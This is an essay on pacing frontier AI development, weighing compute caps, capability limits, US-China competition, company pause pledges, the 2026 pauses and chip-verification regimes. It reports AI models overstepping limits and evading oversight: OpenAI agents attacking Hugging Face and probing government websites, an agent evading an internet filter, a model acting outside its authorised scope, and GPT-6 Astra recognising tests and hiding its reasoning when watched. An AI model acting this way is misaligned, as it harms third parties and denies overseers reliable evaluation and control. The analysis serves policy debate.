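Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

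How much the American lead allows for slowing down depends on why China is close behind. A December 2026 article on this question in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. That figure uses public release dates, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so the article's author would add about two months to the estimate.

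The author estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not follow American work. This builds on the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation lets China close about half of the 13-month lead that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give America. ChinaTalk prefers the cycling term "drafting" to "distillation" because followers save effort in several ways. For example, a company that waits a few months can buy the same training data more cheaply and skip methods that others have tried without success.

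If American companies cut the compute they use for AI development to a quarter, their compute advantage over Chinese companies would fall from 16 times to 4 times. Because capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the lead from chips alone would halve, from 13 months to 6.5. If Chinese companies still made up half of that, American models would be about three months ahead. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limiting compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. These figures are uncertain because the estimate for distillation relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

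A fixed FLOP cap that applied only to American companies would do more damage. If Chinese companies increased their compute fivefold a year, the rate at which frontier training runs have grown, they would close a 16-fold gap in about 21 months (ln 16 ÷ ln 5 = 1.7 years). At threefold growth, they would need about 30 months. The rivalry argument is therefore strong against a fixed cap on one country, but much weaker against a limit that lets its companies use a set share of a growing supply.

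New American rules may slow China's growth. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply chips to an overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. If Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, lost all overseas computing, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, according to a person familiar with the company cited in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president has told analysts that training of its models will slow. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce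 Department will enforce the rule. But if the export controls that Amodei supports do work, his main objection to a domestic limit is weaker.

Others question whether the race is as he describes it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. On the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the belief that China would race on if America slowed. Chinese standards officials have warned that AI may develop beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Their warning shows that they see the risk, but not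 that China would slow down alone.

These objections don't apply to a cap that also binds China, such as the one in the agreement Scher and colleagues drafted. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes he wouldn't. A mutual deal would also conflict with Amodei's wish for the largest possible lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing won't sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal. China could retaliate by withholding rare earths.

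OpenAI's founders thought a halt infeasible for a different reason. In 2023 they wrote that stopping superintelligence would require something like a "global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Monitoring large training runs would take far less surveillance, because they take place in a limited number of big buildings. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes on-site inspectors who question staff and examine hardware, and compares evading them to taking off without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison holds only for large runs, and small ones matter more as methods improve.

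### The jump when a limit ends

OpenAI raised the problem of compute overhang in February 2023, in the same plan that suggested limiting the growth of compute. The fear is that capability would jump when a limit ended and developers used all the stockpiled chips at once. Many people at the company thought it safer for AGI to arrive soon, partly because fewer chips would have accumulated by then.

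Ho and colleagues' capability scale gives a sense of how much a compute limit would matter. Suppose a limit lasts two years, during which frontier training compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year and methods improve threefold a year. On that scale, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 points, and GPT-5 scores 1.05 points more than GPT-4.

| Limit held for two years | What accumulates | Jump when it ends |
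|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on the compute in a training run | 25 times the compute | 0.55 points, about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Fixed limit on capability | 225 times the effective compute | 0.92 points, nearly nine-tenths of the gap |
| Capabilities research cut from 66 to 15 per cent of compute | 4.4 times the compute, however long the limit lasts | 0.25 points, about a quarter of the gap |

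Under a cap on training compute, developers use better methods as they find them, so only chips accumulate. Under a limit on capability, they can use neither, so both accumulate. The overhang argument is therefore a stronger objection to the capability limits that company leaders favour than to compute caps. The table assumes that research into methods continues at full speed, though a limit might slow it.

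OpenAI would loosen its proposed limits in stages as safety methods improve, which would spread out the jump in capabilities. A government could raise a compute cap in stages too. Chipmakers would also build fewer chips if they expected a cap to last. AI companies have added to any overhang of unused compute, since Altman was asking for more investment in infrastructure by 2024.

### How fast a cap wears out

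Altman told senators in 2023 that any compute figure in law would have to change as algorithms improved, and Anthropic expects the threshold in its own proposal to become inadequate. A compute cap also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of a fixed permitted size yields ten times as much effective compute after 2.1 years, or after 1.3 years if they improve sixfold a year.

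The main reply is that researchers need compute to find better methods. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho's view that there is little reason to expect laboratories with few chips to find such methods faster than laboratories with many. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute as an equally capable rival does research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of its advantage. If the same relation holds for a cut, a company that cuts its compute for capabilities research by a factor of 4.4, as in the last row of the table, would do that research at about 48 per cent of its former speed. A tenfold gain from better methods would then take about 4.4 years instead of 2.1, or 2.7 years instead of 1.3.

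That calculation extends Parrack's estimate beyond the case he made it for, and many of the known improvements in pre-training needed little compute. It also applies only if the cap covers experiments. If a government limited only the size of single training runs, developers could use their spare chips to search for better methods, and the cap might lose its effect sooner. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted deals with this by restricting the research as well.

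Companies that argue better methods will erode a cap on compute still support export controls, although Chinese developers also get more out of each chip every year. The difference is justified because export controls protect a relative lead, and if methods improve equally everywhere, an 11-fold advantage in chips remains 11-fold. A cap, however, is meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, and shared improvements bring everyone closer to that level.

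### What a laboratory can change by itself

Much of the writing on alignment comes from people who can change how a laboratory trains and tests its models but not how many chips the world makes. Google DeepMind's agenda leaves out governance more or less for this reason, and Hobbhahn assumed from the start that no government would sign a major treaty.

Amodei also argues for working from inside a company. In the second part of his essay he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a careful practice is possible and competitors copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that the approach works better for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. A developer that capped its own compute would probably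 lose its lead, and with it most of its influence on competitors.

Amodei gives compute a supporting part because he believes that whether AI is safe or dangerous depends largely on how developers build it. If he is right, limiting the number of chips does less good than improving what developers do with them. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build very capable AI safely, or how the company would discover that it couldn't. Amodei does promise that it would stop in that case.

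The division of labour explains research agendas and safety frameworks well, but the companies' lobbying poorly. Anthropic publicly supports three bills about chips, so it plainly thinks it can influence who gets them. Each company also controls its own chips and could adopt the 15 per cent limit on capabilities research now, at some sacrifice, without a change in the law.

### The commercial explanation

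Critics attribute several self-interested motives to the companies, and some conflict. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules would burden new companies that lack the money to comply. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the same complaint in Freedom Bunker's account of the November essay. The state newspaper China Daily, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, named three aims: slowing China's progress, winning favourable policy at home and keeping investors enthusiastic.

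These critics explain why a company would ask for restraint. A different argument, based on the value of chips, is needed to explain why it would avoid compute limits. Anthropic's 2028 paper calls compute "the most important ingredient" in frontier models. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. If access to chips has this much influence on who can build powerful AI, limiting it should also be an effective way to slow the leaders, but Anthropic asks governments to limit it for the companies that are behind.

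This pattern doesn't prove a selfish motive, because a company that feared Chinese AI for good reasons would ask for the same thing. The form of the limits is somewhat stronger evidence. A fixed compute cap lets followers catch up with the leader and gives the leader no way to earn an exemption. Amodei's preferred rule blocks a model only if its safeguards haven't kept up, so a company with good safeguards could continue, and Anthropic has built its reputation on safeguards. But the rule also gives every developer a reason to improve its safeguards, which a fixed cap doesn't, so a public-spirited author could also choose it.

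Some compute limits are compatible with companies' commercial interests. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, a company shifts compute away from capabilities research and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. If all its competitors did the same, it might earn more in the short run. Its main worry would be that competitors kept doing the research.

Some evidence points the other way. In February 2023, OpenAI suggested limiting the growth of compute, which would have restricted OpenAI itself. But the suggestion applied only "at some point" and included no mechanism for limiting growth, and the company gave up nothing by publishing it. Three months later, OpenAI no longer mentioned it.

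Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. According to Chhabra, Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world with majority owners based in China, and lost sales as a result. The most direct case is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pre-training its next model, because this temporarily holds back its largest use of compute. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a field where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller internal research has continued, which makes up for some of the lost time.

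Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's price is weak evidence of what the delay cost the company, particularly because its prospectus had already disclosed a delay. The delay does show that Anthropic will hold back its own training for a while, as OpenAI also did after its agents' break-ins. It can't show that Anthropic acts against its interests, because the rise in share price suggests that a reputation for caution can have commercial value.

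### Competition law

Even companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle, because American competition law is particularly strict about agreements between rivals to restrict output. A private deal among several developers to limit their training compute could look like such an agreement. The American Conservative already calls the result of Amodei's proposals a cartel. The legal obstacle is probably why Amodei said in his September plan that some coordination would need government support.

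Competition law is a real obstacle to developers agreeing on a compute cap, but it applies as much to a shared waiting period or perplexity limit. It also doesn't prevent a company from limiting itself or asking Congress for a law. It can therefore explain why the leading developers have not agreed on a cap among themselves, but not why Amodei prefers a different kind of limit in his outline for legislation.

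### Researchers with no models to sell

Hobbhahn, Greenblatt, Clymer and Carlsmith had no products that a compute cap would hurt when they wrote their plans. They still had some ties to AI companies, since people who test frontier models need access to those models, but a direct interest in revenue doesn't explain why compute plays a small part in some of their work.

Division of labour better explains why compute has a supporting part, since Greenblatt worked on both Plan A, which calls for governments to control chips, and the company roadmap, which doesn't. The argument about the usefulness of time also fits, because the roadmap relies on it. Independent researchers take overhang and erosion seriously too, but still support compute limits. To deal with overhang, Kokotajlo's plan calls for destroying newer chips if an agreement collapses. To deal with erosion, several proposals would lower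 the limit as methods improve.

In late 2026, independent writers often chose compute when they considered what governments should do. Dean and Larsen would limit the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. Parrack gives a cap on research compute as his example of pacing, and argues that America can accept one because it has about nine times as much compute as China. Company leaders considering the same question that autumn proposed using waiting periods, capability thresholds and perplexity.

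Commercial interest is one explanation for that split. Another is that people base their proposals on what they can measure. Outsiders can estimate a company's chips from satellite images and financial reports, but only the company knows its models' perplexity on private code or the day a training run finished. Company staff may also have better reasons than outsiders to distrust compute as a guide to capability, because they have watched reinforcement learning produce large gains that FLOP counts didn't predict. The proposals alone aren't enough to tell how much each explanation matters. A company could give better evidence of its motives by supporting a compute limit that applied to both itself and its competitors, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has done so.

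## Whether these plans can stop anything if alignment falls behind

The lack of a compute limit on the leading developers may not matter if the safety work they rely on keeps up with their models' capabilities. If it falls behind, the developers will need another way to slow or stop development, and critics doubt that their plans provide one that would work.

### What a stop requires

A plan can stop dangerous development only if it has:

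- a *signal* that alignment has fallen behind
- somebody who is *bound to act* on the signal, even at great cost
- a *hold over rivals*, so that they have to stop too

Critics say that alignment-first plans rely on unreliable signals, impose few binding duties and do nothing to constrain rivals. Some see compute as the most enforceable way to constrain them, because governments can count chips and cut off the supply.

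The tests that should provide the signal to stop have become less reliable. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognized about half the time that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Developers can also miss warning signs outside their tests. Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI discovered this only after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

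If a company can't restrain its rivals, a pause sets it back further as AI takes over research. Today a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. 80,000 Hours points out that a rival whose AI did all its research could do several months' work in that time. If the rival's research ran at five times today's speed, a six-week pause would put the company 30 weeks of progress behind at today's pace, which is more than the usual gap between American frontier developers.

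### The critics' case

Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, argue that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, including regulators and any future standards body. They therefore don't think licences and inspections could make it safe. They would forbid building it until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. They accept that this could take decades.

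They also think a stop has to be global. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their agreement therefore combines chip monitoring, which should reveal secret violations, with penalties for open ones. The penalties start with sanctions and visa bans, and countries could then disrupt a project by other means.

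This argument is most convincing to people who share its premise that alignment is far from solved. Someone who expects present methods to work with some improvement could reasonably accept a shorter stop and less control over rivals. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and that advances in AI would make the agreement less effective.

Mowshowitz is more concerned with who would have to act. He thinks Amodei's position assumes that good operations and moderate caution can reduce AI's risks to an acceptable level. He agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's models, but calls the standard Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate". The major developers already test their models before release, so a law requiring tests would change little unless someone had the power to act on a bad result. He worries less than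 Amodei about China overtaking the United States, so leverage over Chinese developers matters less to his argument.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae compared his warning with the essay Amodei published a few days later calling for a slowdown, and found that they agreed on the danger but not on what to do about it. The only step Anthropic had taken alone was to let in embedded evaluators, and the slowdown still depended on others. Coxon blamed the institution rather than the people in it, which is a reason to want rules from outside the company, but not necessarily rules about compute.

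### The pledges to pause

The clearest commitment to act was Anthropic's 2023 pledge to stop training if a model neared the ASL-3 danger level before the safeguards were ready. There is no public record of the pledge ever stopping a training run, and Anthropic did not pause training when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in 2025.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, partly for fear of falling behind. No failed test or accident forced the change. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), outside reviewers described the new position as "consideration" of a pause, depending on what competitors do.

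Under OpenAI's 2025 clause on competitors, if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could decide how to respond, including by relaxing its own safeguards. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. If each company can relax its rules when a competitor does, a single careless company can give all the others an excuse to do the same.

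For the index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The existential safety grade covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its internal monitoring and control, its own safety research, and its support for outside research.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
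| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The grades are expert opinions, and the reviewers chose how to weight each indicator. The Future of Life Institute also campaigned for the six-month pause in 2023, so it isn't neutral. Its finding about the pledges is stronger evidence than the grades, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

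The companies' newer calls for a slowdown don't restore the old pledges because, as the Future of Life Institute points out, no company has committed to slowing down first. Hahn objects in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that Anthropic didn't specify what alignment research would have to achieve before development resumed.

### The stops of 2026

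OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what the company stopped in August, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what Anthropic paused at about the same time. The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported OpenAI's decisions in September.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | What rivals did meanwhile |
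|---|---|---|---|
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run (August) | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face; Astra's skill at hacking | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the largest run | Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments and outside cyber tests for several weeks |
| OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models with tools (September) | An agent in training evaded an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
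| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Open-ended | Google released four Gemini 4 models; Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model (November) | Anthropic's decision to require better security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January | OpenAI proposed a limit based on perplexity |

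The Associated Press instead linked OpenAI's September pause to OpenAI agents probing US government websites over the summer. In every case, the company itself decided when to stop and when it would be ready to resume.

These stops are evidence that companies will sometimes act without a law or a compute limit. OpenAI even shelved a model it had planned to sell. But most of the triggers were incidents that had already happened or tests of a finished model, and by then a more capable model might have done serious damage. Anthropic's delay is the exception. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay.

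Rivals also slowed down for a while in August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to the caution flag in motor racing, which bars overtaking, but noted that there was no formal agreement. The companies were soon releasing new models again.

The stops were also short compared with the time alignment might need. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and a six-week delay is only 6 to 12 per cent of that. He said the company would extend the delay if its safety progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

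Outsiders can't confirm the dates because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Tech Trenches still accepts that the company postponed something, because a false statement about the delay in Anthropic's prospectus would have carried legal risk. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei said the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. That delay was longer than the November one, but it postponed a release rather than a training run.

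### What a fallback based on compute would need

Restricting computing power as a fallback would give governments leverage over rivals that voluntary pauses don't. It would need a register of chips, a way to verify what the chips are used for, agreed limits, and consequences for breaking those limits.

The register of AI chips would start from the supply chain. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to enforce AI agreements, one Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and one Taiwanese company dominates the final assembly of AI chips. This makes new chips fairly easy to track, but governments would still have to find the millions already sold.

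Verification is further from ready. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that can report what a chip is doing.

Draft limits exist, but governments haven't agreed to any. Barnett proposes banning training runs above a threshold, moving large clusters into monitored data centres, and leaving people free to use existing models. But if somebody had already built a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to monitor inference, including on small clusters that could run it. Alignment-first plans may need this more intrusive system because their tests come after training.

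A *consequence* works only if other countries have time to respond. *AI breakout time* is based on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited Iran's equipment and uranium so that it would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb. For an AI agreement to give a year's warning of a secret 10^26 FLOP run, a cheater must have fewer than about 7,900 unmonitored H100s, at the speed assumed in the worked example. If methods improve threefold in a year, the limit falls to about 2,600.

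*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI competition between two countries and shows how compute overhang would shorten the warning time. If countries keep making chips while they pause AI development, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier faster with each year of the pause.

### Halting the production of training chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a working paper that proposes a "hardwired pause" to address this problem. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Countries would phase out the older training chips.

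A model's weights stay fixed when it answers a question. Training also has to work backwards through the model to calculate how to change each weight, then store the new values. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs. Some designs could go further by building an approved model's weights into the circuits, according to a Mint article by three of the paper's authors. Such chips have sold poorly because new models quickly make them obsolete, but a pause would remove that disadvantage. Researchers could still use training-capable chips in internationally supervised facilities.

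The chips would need careful design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates their feasibility as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years. It warns that people could probably adapt some existing inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training with little effort.

In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian, a statistician who co-wrote the paper, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. He thinks it would be very hard to hide a project of that size by pretending to use the chips for something else. But the 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had already delivered could equip dozens of such projects, so a production halt would do little until governments had found most of those chips. Fithian expects tax and sales records to help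 governments find them, because businesses have good reason to declare such expensive equipment.

The paper considers only the case where the United States and China both want to pause and can each verify that the other has paused. Co-author Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, says political willingness may be the hardest part.

A single government could act sooner on a smaller scale. The AI Futures Project suggests a temporary, mandatory pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Auditors would still have to check how the companies used their chips, but the rule would not require a new chip design. It would not bind companies abroad.

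### Would a law and embedded evaluators be enough?

Supporters of Amodei's approach can reply that the third requirement is partly a legal problem. If a law let an agency block training at every American frontier company, none of them would fall behind another by obeying. The agency would already know who the companies were, so it wouldn't need a chip register to find them. Evaluators with desks and badges inside each company could report whether it had stopped. According to Infobae, the evaluators could publish their findings, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked.

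Evaluators can report a problem, but somebody else has to act on it. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes an emergency shutdown power. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz warns that enforcement would depend on one official in the Commerce Department. If that official chose not to act, nobody else could, because the bill would permanently override state laws in this area.

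A national law also leaves foreign rivals free to continue. *Agreements Have a Clock* simulates a leading country that limits the monthly risk its companies may take and delays their use of new models for research. In the simulation, these rules reduce the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe, but raise the global chance if the country behind keeps racing. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and the danger would be smaller if Mowshowitz is right that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. A national law could gain some months, but a pause lasting years would need foreign developers to stop too.

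### Would a compute regime work, and who might abuse it?

Hahn doubts that an international pause is enforceable. He cites Anthropic's warning that training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and argues that arms control managed the deployment of weapons rather than pausing physics research. The inspection systems used in arms control took decades to build.

Fithian's estimate is a good answer for training runs at today's frontier but a weaker one for smaller runs. *How to Catch a GPU* accepts that smaller numbers of chips are easier to obtain secretly, but finds no measurable cluster size at which tracking fails completely. Broader limits would lead inspectors to more often examine people who had done nothing wrong.

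Scher and colleagues would enforce their restrictions on research by using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to check on people with the skills to do the restricted research, who they estimate number in the thousands or tens of thousands. A government could misuse such a system to watch scientists for other reasons. A hardwired pause could turn the companies whose models were already approved into monopolists. The *Mint* article acknowledges this danger and calls for regulators to prevent those companies from exploiting their position. The officials who approved models for the new chips would also have great influence over which AI people could use.

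### Preparing without committing to a pause

Governments could build the tools for a compute limit without deciding to use them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. It also wants national AI institutes to work together on the technical capacity for verification. Barnett defines the goal as keeping governments able to impose sufficient restrictions if they decide that further development is unacceptably risky.

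People who disagree about alignment can still agree that governments should register chips and test verification equipment. A company that expects its safety work to succeed would lose little from these measures, although it might worry that a government able to stop development would do so too readily.

The preparations would have to start well before anyone needed them. If engineers began designing inference-only chips in December 2026 and took the estimated one to four years, the chips would be ready between late 2027 and late 2030. Only the early end of that range would come before OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher.
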